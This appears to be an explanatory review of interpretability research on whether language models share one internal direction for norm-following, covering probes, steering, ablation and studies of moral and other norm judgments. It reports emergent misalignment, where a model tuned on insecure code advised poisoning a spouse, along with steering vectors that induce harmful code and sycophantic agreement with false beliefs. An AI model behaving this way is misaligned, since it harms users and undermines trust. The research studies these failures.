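# Is there a shared internal direction for norm-following in language models?

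## The question, the terms and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to act as an assistant that answers questions, writes code and follows instructions. A norm domain is a family of standards by which something is done well or badly, such as honesty, manners, grammar, code quality or obedience to instructions. Almost everything a model produces falls under at least one of these domains. Researchers who study the internal workings of models ask whether a model has one general representation of doing things properly, which covers all norm domains, or a separate representation for each.

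Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment from early 2025 that made the question concrete. Jan Betley and colleagues took several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained them further on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The examples did not label the code as insecure or concern anything outside programming. When the researchers then posed as someone who had had enough of their husband and asked what to do, a retrained model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others. Careless code and advice on poisoning have little in common as text, so the result suggests that something inside the model links the quality of code to decency towards people.

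People disagreed from the first week about what that link might be. The blogger thezvi collected the early reactions in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, inferred a "central preference vector" in which good things of all kinds, including secure code, had become entangled. thezvi called the retrained model "antinormative", meaning that it does what looks worst because it looks worst. Ben Hoffman, another commentator, pointed out that people use the same words of approval and disapproval for code and for conduct, so it would be efficient for a system that compresses human writing to store the two together. Researchers at OpenAI proposed a different explanation, in which the model learns many personas from its training text and the insecure code strengthens a villainous one. In that case the link would be a type of character and need not involve a general standard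 of conduct.

The answer matters for how developers make models safe. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky describes the bad case as a game of whack-a-mole. If insecure code, hostility to humans and power-seeking all rest on different representations, developers must find and suppress each one, and can never be sure they have found them all. A shared representation would let them suppress all of these behaviors with a single intervention. If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* sees a similar reason for hope in the insecure-code result, since tuning a model to act well in one respect could improve it in many, but counts this as only minor good news. Yudkowsky noted the risk that a failure in one place could turn the model bad everywhere.

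### Hidden states, directions and the tools that act on them

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) called the hidden state or residual stream, which every layer of the network updates. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons that processes the result. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last one.

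A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states, and how far a state lies along it can stand for how strongly some property is present. To find a direction for politeness, researchers run the model on polite and on rude examples, record the hidden state h at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

d = (average of h over the polite examples) − (average of h over the rude examples)

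This is the difference-of-means direction. It is crude, but Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, who compared methods on hundreds of concepts in two of Google's Gemma models, found it among the best for detecting a concept in a text. A linear probe reaches a direction by another route. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, and a training procedure picks the weights that best separate the labelled examples. The weights themselves form a vector, so researchers can compare a probe with a difference of means, or with another probe, by cosine similarity:

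cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state while the model runs, with a number α that sets the strength and the sign of the push:

h′ = h + αd

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the state lies along the direction. With u = d / ‖d‖, the same direction scaled to length 1, the formula is

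h′ = h − (h · u)u

Researchers usually apply this at every token and every layer, as in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), because later layers could otherwise add the removed component back.

Two further tools, sparse autoencoders and activation patching, start from the parts of the model rather than from a chosen contrast. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) caution in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that a feature is a coordinate of this approximation and may not match any established concept. Activation patching copies the output of one component, such as an attention head, from a run on one prompt into a run on a slightly different prompt. If the answer changes, that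 component carries some of the difference between the prompts.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) combines these tools. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests that involved a conflict of values. It asked for clarification on 42 and answered most of the others. A probe on the hidden state just before the response predicted whether the model would ask, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. Using a far smaller model that had written none of the responses still gave 0.72 on the same prompts, so a good part of what the probe detected was the ambiguity of the requests. The researchers then computed a difference of means from half of the requests and added it to the hidden state on the other 50. As the strength went from −12 to +12, the share of clarifying questions rose from 0% to 86%. Projecting the direction out reduced clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9,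 and from 23 to 5 when the halves were swapped. Projecting out a random direction changed almost nothing.

The directions from the two halves, each estimated from 50 examples, had a cosine of only 0.82, even though they are presumably estimates of the same direction. So 0.82 is the most agreement we should expect between the directions for honesty and politeness.

### Three views and what they predict

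The one-axis view holds that a single direction represents norm-following in all domains. The separate-norms view holds that each domain has its own direction, which researchers can change without changing the others. The mixed view holds that a model has general, partly shared and domain-specific directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) proposed the mixed view for truth and lying in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, and it extends naturally to norms in general.

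| Test | One-axis view | Separate-norms view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the directions of two domains | As high as the noise in the estimates allows | Near chance | In between, and different from pair to pair |
| Probe from one domain, applied in another | Works about as well as at home | No better than guessing | Works for some pairs; a probe trained on all domains together works in all |
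| Steering or ablation in one domain | Moves conduct in every domain | Leaves the other domains alone | Moves the others in part |
| Training on bad behaviour in one domain | Spreads everywhere | Stays where it began | Spreads to some domains more than to others |

The mixed view is the hardest to refute because almost any intermediate result fits it. The interesting questions are how much of each direction is general and whether the general part affects the model's behavior.

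The prediction about steering follows from the formula. Adding αd changes the reading along another unit direction e by α(d · e), so any two directions that are not perpendicular will interfere. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of steering, lists this side effect among the method's open problems. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured such side effects and found them largest on social behaviours and normative judgment, above 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on the other models, whichever behaviour the researchers targeted. This seems to support a shared direction for norms, but the pattern also varied with the model and the steering method, which one fixed axis would not predict.

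### A worked example

Suppose that a is the direction for honesty and b the direction for politeness, both of length 1. Each consists of a part of length s along a common direction g and a private part, p for honesty and q for politeness, where g, p and q are perpendicular to one another and also of length 1:

a = s g + √(1 − s²) p

b = s g + √(1 − s²) q

Every term in the product a · b vanishes except the one that contains g twice, so the cosine is s². A cosine of 0.8 therefore means a shared part of length 0.89, and a cosine of 0.18 means one of length 0.42. In the second case, steering along either direction moves the hidden state along the common axis by 42% of the step, even though the two directions look almost unrelated.

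Ablation has a similar problem. Projecting b out of a leaves 1 − cos² of the squared length, which is 36% at a cosine of 0.8 and 97% at 0.18. The shared part shrinks to a fraction 1 − s² of its original size, which is 20% at a cosine of 0.8 and 82% at 0.18. If removing the politeness direction leaves honesty intact, the two may still depend on a common axis that the ablation barely affected.

Pooling the domains is a better way to detect a common direction g than comparing them in pairs, where it can be hard to see. If the directions for ten domains all have cosines of 0.18 with one another, their average has a cosine of 0.83 with g, because the shared parts add up while the parts specific to each domain largely cancel.

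Whether a cosine is large enough to be meaningful depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, the model that Dunefsky used. Dunefsky fitted four steering vectors in that model, each on a single example, to produce four different kinds of harmful code. Their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, and all four vectors also made harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely. By the formula above, the median cosine of 0.27 corresponds to a shared part of about 0.52.

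However, the random baseline makes such results look stronger than they are, because hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues estimated that their data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so they prefer a cosine adjusted for the spread of the data. In 100 dimensions, the typical chance cosine is 0.1. A cosine of 0.18 is about thirteen times chance under the random baseline, but less than twice chance in 100 dimensions.

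### Judging conduct and behaving well

A person can recognise a rude reply and still send it, and the same gap exists in models. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, in twelve models with public weights. In all twelve, many of the attention heads most active when the model assessed a false statement on its own were also the most active when a user pressed it to agree with one. Pandey then set the output of these shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B. Sycophantic agreement jumped from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in telling true statements from false ones went from 69% to 70%. The model's behaviour changed and its judgment did not. (Qwen3-8B, which Pandey also offers as a case of preserved accuracy, scored 50% before and after. Guessing would do as well on a balanced true-or-false test, so that model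 adds little.)

Asking a model for verdicts on finished sentences measures how it judges, while steering or retraining it and then scoring what it writes measures how it behaves. Finding a single direction for verdicts on theft, rudeness and bad grammar would be a real discovery, but it would not show whether the model uses that direction when it writes.

Pandey's results also show that two domains can share components without sharing a direction. When models agreed or disagreed with opinions that have no factual answer, the heads involved overlapped with those for factual errors but wrote to a nearly perpendicular direction, with cosines below 0.14 in absolute value. Patching experiments that find common heads are therefore weak evidence for a common direction. It is also possible for different components to write to the same direction.

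### Information a model holds and information it uses

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes many studies from 2016 to 2019 that used probes to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles and even sentence length from hidden states. These results show only that a classifier can extract the information, not that the network uses it to decide what to write.

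Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far the features in a truth probe's direction overlap with those that influence a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and broke the probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder features. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly on both flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. An overlap of 12 is still about twenty times what chance would give, so the probe's direction did include some features that influence the answer, but most of its features had little effect.

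This matters for the mixed view because a general direction could let a probe succeed in every domain and still have almost no effect on what the model does. Ying and colleagues report roughly this for truth. Steering along their most general direction did not help the model favour correct answers, but steering along narrower ones did.

### Norms, valence, prompt format and cue words

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, which is usually more than the one difference the researcher intended. Liga and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which the model has to complete. The prompt has moral content, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the answer could be responding to any of these.

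Valence is a subtler confound. Most norm violations are also unpleasant to read about, so a direction that separates kindness from cruelty may only separate pleasant from unpleasant. The control is a pair of phrases, one describing something good that happens to a person and the other something bad, such as an illness, where nobody has done anything right or wrong. Prompt format can also be a confound. If the honest examples are all statements and the dishonest ones are all replies to a user, the direction will include the difference between statements and replies, and a second direction from examples with the same flaw will resemble it for that reason alone. Other possible confounds are the vocabulary of praise and blame that Hoffman mentioned and the villainous persona from the OpenAI explanation.

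Clean separation between two sets of examples does not guarantee that the difference between their means gives the right direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built artificial hidden states with a known true direction. The better the two sets separated, relative to their internal spread, the closer the difference of means came to the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the interfering factors in that simulation varied at random. A factor that accompanies the norm in every example would improve the separation while making the estimated direction less accurate.

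If g is pleasantness in the worked example, honesty and politeness have a cosine of 0.8 when each direction has a component of length 0.89 along pleasantness, even if their normative parts have nothing in common. The cosine measures how much two directions share, but we can tell what they share only from how the examples were designed.

### What a low cosine leaves open

A low cosine is not decisive either. Ying and colleagues object to the common inference, in work on truth, that dissimilar probes or failed transfer show there is no general direction. A general direction may exist even if no single domain's examples are enough to isolate it. Noise can also make two vectors for the same behaviour look like vectors for different behaviours. In its study of clarifying questions, *From Behavior to Mechanism* also fitted a regularised regression to each half of the data. The regression separated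 new examples about as well as the difference of means did, but the two regression vectors had a cosine of only 0.29, against 0.82 for the two difference-of-means vectors.

There is also a theoretical reason, given in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026). The paper considers the matrix J that converts a small change in the hidden state into a change in the scores of possible next words. If J sends some vector w to zero, then J(v + w) = Jv, so steering with v + w has the same effect as steering with v. Since w can be any length, two vectors with the same effect can have almost any cosine. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this by extracting vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, with two methods in each of two models. The cosines between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, and the steered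 outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The algebra is more convincing than the experiment, though it holds exactly only for small pushes. In the experiment, vectors pointing in very different directions may have given the same result because neither had much effect.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides independent support from 36 behaviours in Llama 2. Seven styles of training prompt produced clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, but the vectors steered the model about equally well.

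Cosine similarities therefore need to be combined with interventions. The best evidence for one shared axis would be a direction found in a single domain, using examples matched for valence, format and wording. Adding this direction would change the model's conduct in a distant domain, and projecting it out would weaken good conduct there. To support the separate-norms view, researchers would need to find a direction that strongly changes how the model follows one norm without affecting the others. A probe trained on all domains at once would also have to find nothing they have in common.

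## Morality, manners, prudence, taste and evidence judged on matched phrases

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether moral judgment is a separate faculty. Elliot Turiel (1983) distinguished moral from conventional transgressions by how serious people find them, how generally the rule holds and whether it depends on an authority. For example, hitting a classmate is wrong even if the teacher permits it, but talking without raising a hand is wrong only if the teacher forbids it. Jonathan Haidt (2001) and Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich (2007) described moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity to evaluate conduct. In November 2026, Liga and colleagues studied the same question in language models, whose parts researchers can copy, remove and measure. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether a model uses the same components to judge a theft, a rude remark and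 a careless inference.

The prompt about stolen medicine mixes moral content, a judgment of conduct and the word "morally". To separate these, the researchers wrote short phrases that vary one of the three at a time, and ran them through 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These are seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each in two versions: base (before assistant training) and instruction-tuned (after it).

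### Matched pairs and five annotators

Each item is a minimal pair of short phrases, one better and one worse, that differ in one to three tokens. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. The other norm pairs concern manners (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), taste (trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a mansion), prudence and evidence. Prudence means a person's own interests, as in inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. Evidence means how carefully someone handles information, as in verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it, whereas truth probes test whether a statement is true. Nobody acts in the descriptive pairs, one of which compares the harvest after steady rain with the harvest after a drought.

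Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended category of each. They chose the better version, decided whether the phrase called for a judgment of anyone's conduct or work, and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference was a matter of each standard. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four of the five picked the intended better version and saw the intended kind of standard. That left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 from the four other norms and 40 descriptive. The annotators gave the moral pairs an average of 2.8 for morality and the other norm pairs 0.2, so people see a sharp difference between the two groups. The norms do not include grammar. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models to rate sentences for both morality and grammaticality.

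Before running any model on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues also fixed their hypotheses, the answer words, the heads to test and the range of results that would count as no difference. A search over hundreds of attention heads always turns up some that look special, and fixing the plan in advance limits the temptation to invent explanations for them. The plan covers the main comparison of heads, but several other results below, including those from removing heads and adding directions, are exploratory.

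### From a pair of phrases to the share of one head

The main prompts open with two fixed sentences, which call a sunny day at the beach good and a flat tire bad and so make an evaluative next word likely. Then comes the phrase, followed by "is morally" or only by "is". The model does not write an answer. The researchers read the probabilities of its next word and compute a score:

S = P(14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good") − P(14 negative words, such as "wrong" and "bad")

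The gap of a pair, which represents the model's judgment of that pair, is S for the better version minus S for the worse one. If S is 0.50 for comforting the child and −0.30 for mocking the child, the gap is 0.80.

To measure what one head contributes, the researchers run the prompt about mocking again, but replace that head's output at every token with its output from the run about comforting. If the score rises from −0.30 to −0.23, the head has an effect of 0.07 on this pair. They repeat this for every head in the model and divide:

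share of head h = |effect of h| / (sum of |effects| over all heads)

Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads, and their absolute effects on a moral pair add up to about 3.5. The head in the example would account for 2% of that total, ten times the average share of 0.2%.

The division matters because the average effect of all heads in that model was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on descriptive ones. On raw effects, 442 of the 512 heads responded significantly more to the moral pairs. When the researchers replaced the descriptive pairs with pairs about other norms, in the same "is morally" prompt, the ratio of average effects fell to 1.03. The raw comparison had therefore mostly measured something other than morality, such as the wording of the prompt. The same mistake is possible in any study that classifies a component as moral because it responds more to moral than to neutral text.

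### Ten heads shared by all five standards

For each model, a search on 73 older moral pairs had selected the ten heads whose effects on moral pairs most exceeded their effects on descriptive pairs. The planned test was to divide these heads' share of the effect on the new moral pairs by their share on pairs about other norms. If the heads were specific to morality, the ratio would be well above 1.

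Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie inside 0.8 to 1.25, the range the plan set for no meaningful preference. Selecting the heads on moral pairs should, if anything, have pushed the ratio above 1, which makes the result more convincing. The result also holds when morality is compared with each of the other norms separately, where the ratios are 0.95 to 1.09 with "morally" and 0.91 to 0.94 without it. Equality is less well established for any single model than for the group, because individual ratios range from 0.70 to 1.22 and, with "morally" in the prompt, only eight models have an interval entirely inside the plan's range.

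Some heads favour one kind of norm. The researchers used half of the pairs to choose the ten heads that leaned most towards moral content. On fresh pairs, these heads' share for moral content was 1.1 to 1.7 times their share for other norms. When heads were instead chosen to separate two kinds of non-moral norm from the other two, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Morality therefore differs from the other norms about as much as they differ from one another, which fits a mixed view in which the norms have a large part in common and there is some specialisation for every kind.

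Copying a head's output shows that the head can change the answer, but not whether the model needs it. Replacing the output of all ten heads with its average over many prompts removes whatever they contribute about a particular phrase. With the cue, this removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on the other norm pairs. Without the cue, it removed 18% and 21%. Replacing random sets of ten heads removed about 1%. The same heads also mattered when the prompt was only the phrase and "is", with no example sentences to suggest a verdict. These effects are large for ten heads, but most of the preference depends on parts of the model that this test did not remove, and those parts could be shared less evenly.

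The heads also affect judgments of scenarios that were not written for the study. ETHICS, an older benchmark, contains everyday scenarios labeled acceptable, such as training an enormous dog to shake hands, or unacceptable, such as smothering a crying baby. On 400 of them, removing the ten heads reduced the difference in average score between the two classes by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. The models could still tell the classes apart. In prompts with "morally", the chance that an acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. All these scenarios concern morality, so the result cannot show whether judgments about other norms depend on the heads in the same way.

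### One direction that moves every verdict

Norms can share heads without sharing a direction, as Pandey's work on sycophancy showed, so Liga and colleagues also tested directions. They took the hidden state at the last token, three quarters of the way through each model, and subtracted the mean for the worse versions from the mean for the better ones. The direction from moral pairs and the direction from the other norm pairs had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model. If each direction is a unit vector made up of a common part and a private part, the common part has a length of 0.85 to 0.97. In the study of clarifying questions, directions from two halves of the same data had a cosine of only 0.82, so the cosines here may be close to the highest that samples of this size allow.

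The researchers then computed a single direction from half of the moral and other norm pairs combined and added it to the hidden state on the remaining pairs. In all 14 models, one step raised the score of both versions of a pair by 40 to 240% of the gap. This held for moral, other norm and descriptive pairs, with and without "morally".

The one-axis view predicts this result for judgments, but the answer words could also explain it. The score uses the same 28 answer words for every kind of pair, and three quarters of the way through its layers, a model has nearly determined its next word. A direction at that depth may represent little more than a tendency to write "good" instead of "bad". One of the paper's own analyses supports this explanation. The researchers built a direction from the answer words alone, and reversing it at that depth reversed most or all of the gap for every kind of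 pair in the Llama models they tested.

The ten heads are harder to explain away like this. They directly contribute only about 2% of the difference between positive and negative answers, so most of their influence passes through later components. At the last token, they attend more than the average head does to the final cue and to the words that distinguish the two versions, and equally so for moral and other norms. They seem to help form the verdict before the model chooses a word.

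### Good conduct and good luck

A component that serves morality, manners and evidence alike may still have nothing to do with norms as such. The ten heads accounted for about a fifth more of the total effect on norm pairs than on descriptive pairs, but this difference could come from subject matter rather than from judging conduct. The norm pairs describe someone doing something, whereas the descriptive pairs are about things, such as the taste of strawberries.

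So the researchers added a control for valence, using pairs about a person's good or bad luck, such as winning or losing the raffle at the village fair, or getting through the winter with or without a cold. Without the cue, the heads had the same share on 58 such pairs as on the norm pairs (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.09). The difference of a fifth came from whether the pairs were about people or things.

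| Kind of pair | Share of the ten heads, with "morally" | Share of the ten heads, without "morally" | Gap lost on removal, with and without "morally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral conduct | 5.4 | 4.4 | 23%, 18% |
| Other norms | 5.5 | 4.9 | 28%, 21% |
| Good or bad luck of a person | 5.0 | 4.9 | – |
| Quality of a thing or situation | 4.6 | 4.0 | 25%, 14% |

The table gives each share as a multiple of the share for ten random heads, averaged over the models. The ten heads have at least four times the random share even for strawberries and harvests.

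The direction from descriptive pairs is also similar to the directions from norm pairs, with cosines of 0.62 to 0.88, and the direction from norm pairs shifts verdicts on descriptive pairs too. "Norm-following" is therefore too narrow a name for the shared part, which looks like evaluation in general, covering what is good or bad for someone as well as what someone does well or badly.

With "morally" in the prompt, however, the heads had an 11% larger share on norm pairs than on pairs about luck. This could be a trace of something specific to norms, or it could come from the oddness of the prompt, since winning a raffle is neither morally right nor wrong. The luck pairs were also less well validated than the main set, because three language models checked them instead of the human annotators. Those models had agreed well with the annotators on the main pairs, but were more lenient about which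 pairs to keep.

### What the models keep apart

The models can tell the standards apart despite the common verdict. Liga and colleagues ended the prompt with "is a matter of", after five examples that supplied the vocabulary. Each model ranked the standard that the annotators had seen as the most probable of the five in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, the figure was 54 to 76%. Most of the errors were understandable, such as confusing taste with manners or morality with evidence.

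This ability could rest on topic alone, since moral pairs mention children and theft more often than pairs about hedges do. To separate topic from standard, the researchers wrote twins that differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral twin from the hidden states about 90% of the time. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the gap in the models' verdicts was larger for the twin that endangers someone else, and it was never smaller.

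The researchers used a Jacobian lens to test whether the information about the standard affects the verdict in the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters. The lens approximates the remaining layers of a model with one matrix, and so estimates which next words a hidden state already makes likely. It also gives the direction in which the hidden state must move to make any given set of words more likely. The direction for moral words, relative to words for the other standards, separated moral from other norm pairs well even when the prompt named no standard. In seven of the eight models, removing this direction at a single layer, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, shrank the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11%. The gap on other norm pairs fell by about half as much or not at all, and the descriptive gap hardly changed.

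The effect is small, but it is evidence against a pure one-axis view. The direction came from vocabulary, so the researchers could not have tuned it to the test pairs. The true effect may also be larger than measured, because they intervened at only one token and one layer. However, the specific fall appeared mainly without the cue, and only one model showed it with "morally" in the prompt.

Other attempts to isolate a moral component were less successful. The researchers selected the few hundred neurons whose responses differed most between moral pairs and other norm pairs. Removing them lowered the moral gap by 5 to 9% in four Llama models and barely changed the other gaps. On the twins, however, removing the same neurons lowered the gap almost equally for both members. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, it fell by 5.9% for the moral twin and 5.4% for the prudential one. These neurons seem to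 respond to the situations that moral pairs describe, such as a risk of injury, rather than to the moral standard itself.

A classifier also identified the right standard in 83% of cases from the output of the ten shared heads alone, but it did equally well with ten random heads, so this information is spread widely through the model. Although the ten shared heads contain it, they did not process moral pairs differently.

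The researchers also added a direction for moral content, computed by subtracting the mean hidden state of the other norm phrases from that of the moral phrases. This made moral words more likely in the "is a matter of" prompt. In the prompt that ends in "is", it unexpectedly lowered the score of every kind of phrase, including those about strawberries. The direction for moral content points partly against the direction for good verdicts, with cosines between −0.01 and −0.47. The model seems to treat a moral topic as somewhat negative, regardless of what the person in the phrase has done.

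### Sparse autoencoder features that followed the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues used 14 sparse autoencoders, spread over seven of the models, and found in each one dozens of features that separated moral from neutral prompts. This at first appeared to be a quite different result, but a search for features that distinguish these two sets of prompts will find ones that detect how the prompt ends. All the moral prompts ended in "is morally", most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically", and the researchers read the features at that last word.

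Swapping the phrases' endings showed that the selected features responded mainly to the word "morally". In one autoencoder for Llama-3.2-1B, their mean activation was 0.150 on moral phrases ending in "morally" and 0.001 on neutral phrases ending in "typically". Swapping the endings raised the activation on neutral phrases to 0.096 and lowered it on moral phrases to 0.007. On the new pairs, the supposedly moral features reached 70 to 99% of their usual activation on descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, when "morally" followed. "Ethically" produced about four fifths of the response that "morally" did, and "socially" about half. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" produced hardly more activation than giving no cue.

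The autoencoders also missed most of what distinguished the two versions of a pair. Let d be the difference between the two hidden states, and d̂ the difference between the autoencoder's two approximations of them. The researchers measured how much of d the approximation captures as

R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²

A perfect copy of the difference scores 1, and assuming no difference scores 0. With the cue, 13 of the 14 autoencoders scored below 0. Without it, scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. The scores were low because the approximation error was larger than the difference between the two versions. In the autoencoders that the researchers examined closely, the error was 16 to 29% of the squared length of the hidden state, while the difference was 4 to 11%. An autoencoder can therefore describe each phrase fairly well and still lose the contrast between comforting and mocking.

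The features are therefore weak evidence in either direction. With "morally" in the prompt, 12 of the 14 autoencoders had more features that separated moral pairs from other norms than features that separated the other norms from one another, which on its own would favour a distinct moral domain. Without the cue, only three did. When the prompt ended in "socially", a word that suits manners, the pairs about manners stood apart instead, in five autoencoders. Part of the apparent moral domain may reflect how well a cue word fits one kind of phrase.

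### Verdicts in one word and choices between options

The results on shared heads so far all come from the probabilities of words such as "good" and "wrong". To test whether the heads matter without such words, Liga and colleagues listed the two versions of a pair as options A and B and ended the prompt with "I choose Option". The models preferred the better version in a median of 90% of the pairs. Removing the ten heads reduced the preference by 24% on moral pairs and 21% on other norm pairs, compared with 5% and 7% for random heads.

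The models varied widely around those medians. Removing the ten heads weakened the preference more than removing any of 20 random sets in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on other norm pairs. In two models, the preference grew instead. In two of the six models that passed this test on moral pairs, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, the removal also destroyed the ability to say which option contained a given word, so the damage was not limited to evaluation. The other four, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B and both versions of Qwen2.5-14B, are the largest models in the study. Shared evaluation may guide choices more in larger models, but four cases are too few to tell.

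The study's closest test of behavior was having the models pick an option. It didn't test whether they would write polite or rude replies, or whether they would lie. The instruction-tuned versions received plain text without conversation markers, so their results show how they complete a sentence, not how they act as assistants.

### Directions for different kinds of moral content

Other work from 2026 compared different kinds of moral concern and found much more separation. Most of it uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of five foundations in 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they used breaches of social convention in the same format,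 following Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. The directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and adding them to the hidden state predictably shifted the models' moral answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the foundations correspond to highly separable axes, and count this in favour of theories with several moral dimensions over theories that reduce morality to harm.

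This seems to contradict the finding of one shared direction, but the two studies subtract different things. Suppose that the average hidden state for violations of one foundation is c + bg + p, where c is common to all the examples, g is a general axis of badness, b is how far the examples lie along it and p is specific to the foundation. The average for breaches of convention is c + b′g + q. The difference is

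(b − b′)g + p − q

Contrasting two kinds of violation is a good way to find what distinguishes them, but if the two sets are about equally bad, the contrast cancels the general axis, however strong, and leaves only the specific parts. Liga and colleagues subtracted worse from better versions within each kind of norm, which keeps the axis and cancels much of the topic. Both results can be true of the same model, as the mixed view holds.

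*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the common part of the moral foundations directly. For each of six foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones with similar structure and topic, in three models from the OLMo family. In the smallest model, the probe directions had a mean cosine of 0.26. By the same formula as before, this corresponds to a common part of length 0.51, well short of the 1 that a single axis would give. Six comparison probes, for sentiment, formality of style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, had a mean cosine of 0.013.

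Grammaticality is a norm and sentiment is close to valence, so if a single axis underlay all evaluation, at least these two directions should agree. The low average cosine does not quite exclude this, because it covers 15 pairs of concepts. A cosine of 0.2 between sentiment and grammaticality would be enough to produce it if the other 14 were zero.

There are also reasons to doubt that the shared component of 0.26 is moral. The probes separate moral from neutral sentences rather than good from bad conduct, so they detect that a sentence has moral content. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, so the probes may be detecting emotion, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that a control with emotional but non-moral sentences is still missing. The raffle test results give some reason to expect that such a control would matter.

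Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the foundation directions in a larger OLMo model, using an independent set of vignettes written by psychologists. Directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 between the two datasets, whereas directions for different foundations within the original dataset had a mean cosine of 0.41 by the same method. Noise explains some of the low similarity between datasets, since there were just five vignettes per foundation, but the shared component may also contain the style of the sentences.

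In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) compared how models represent virtues and vices. They used descriptions of everyday actions that people had judged. For each category, such as care, harm, fairness or cheating, they averaged the hidden states of the most typical examples after subtracting the overall mean. Across 23 models of up to 235 billion parameters, sanctity and degradation pointed in opposite directions, with a mean cosine of −0.75, but care and harm had a cosine of +0.31, and authority and subversion +0.65. Li and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to separate opposed moral categories. The hidden states also only weakly reflected human ratings of how typical an action is of its category, with rank correlations no higher than 0.55.

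A model with a strong general axis from bad to good conduct might seem unable to produce these numbers, but topic can account for them. Suppose that the average for care is t + g and the average for harm is t − g, where t is what they have in common, such as people in need or in pain, and g is perpendicular to it. Their cosine is

(‖t‖² − ‖g‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖g‖²)

A cosine of 0.31 then means that g is 73% as long as t, and a cosine of 0.65 means that it is 46% as long. In both cases the difference of means would still recover g exactly. The positive cosines show that care shares much of its subject matter with harm, and authority with subversion. They do not rule out a single direction that separates the good member of each pair from the bad one.

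## Moral, grammatical and monetary value in the same sentence

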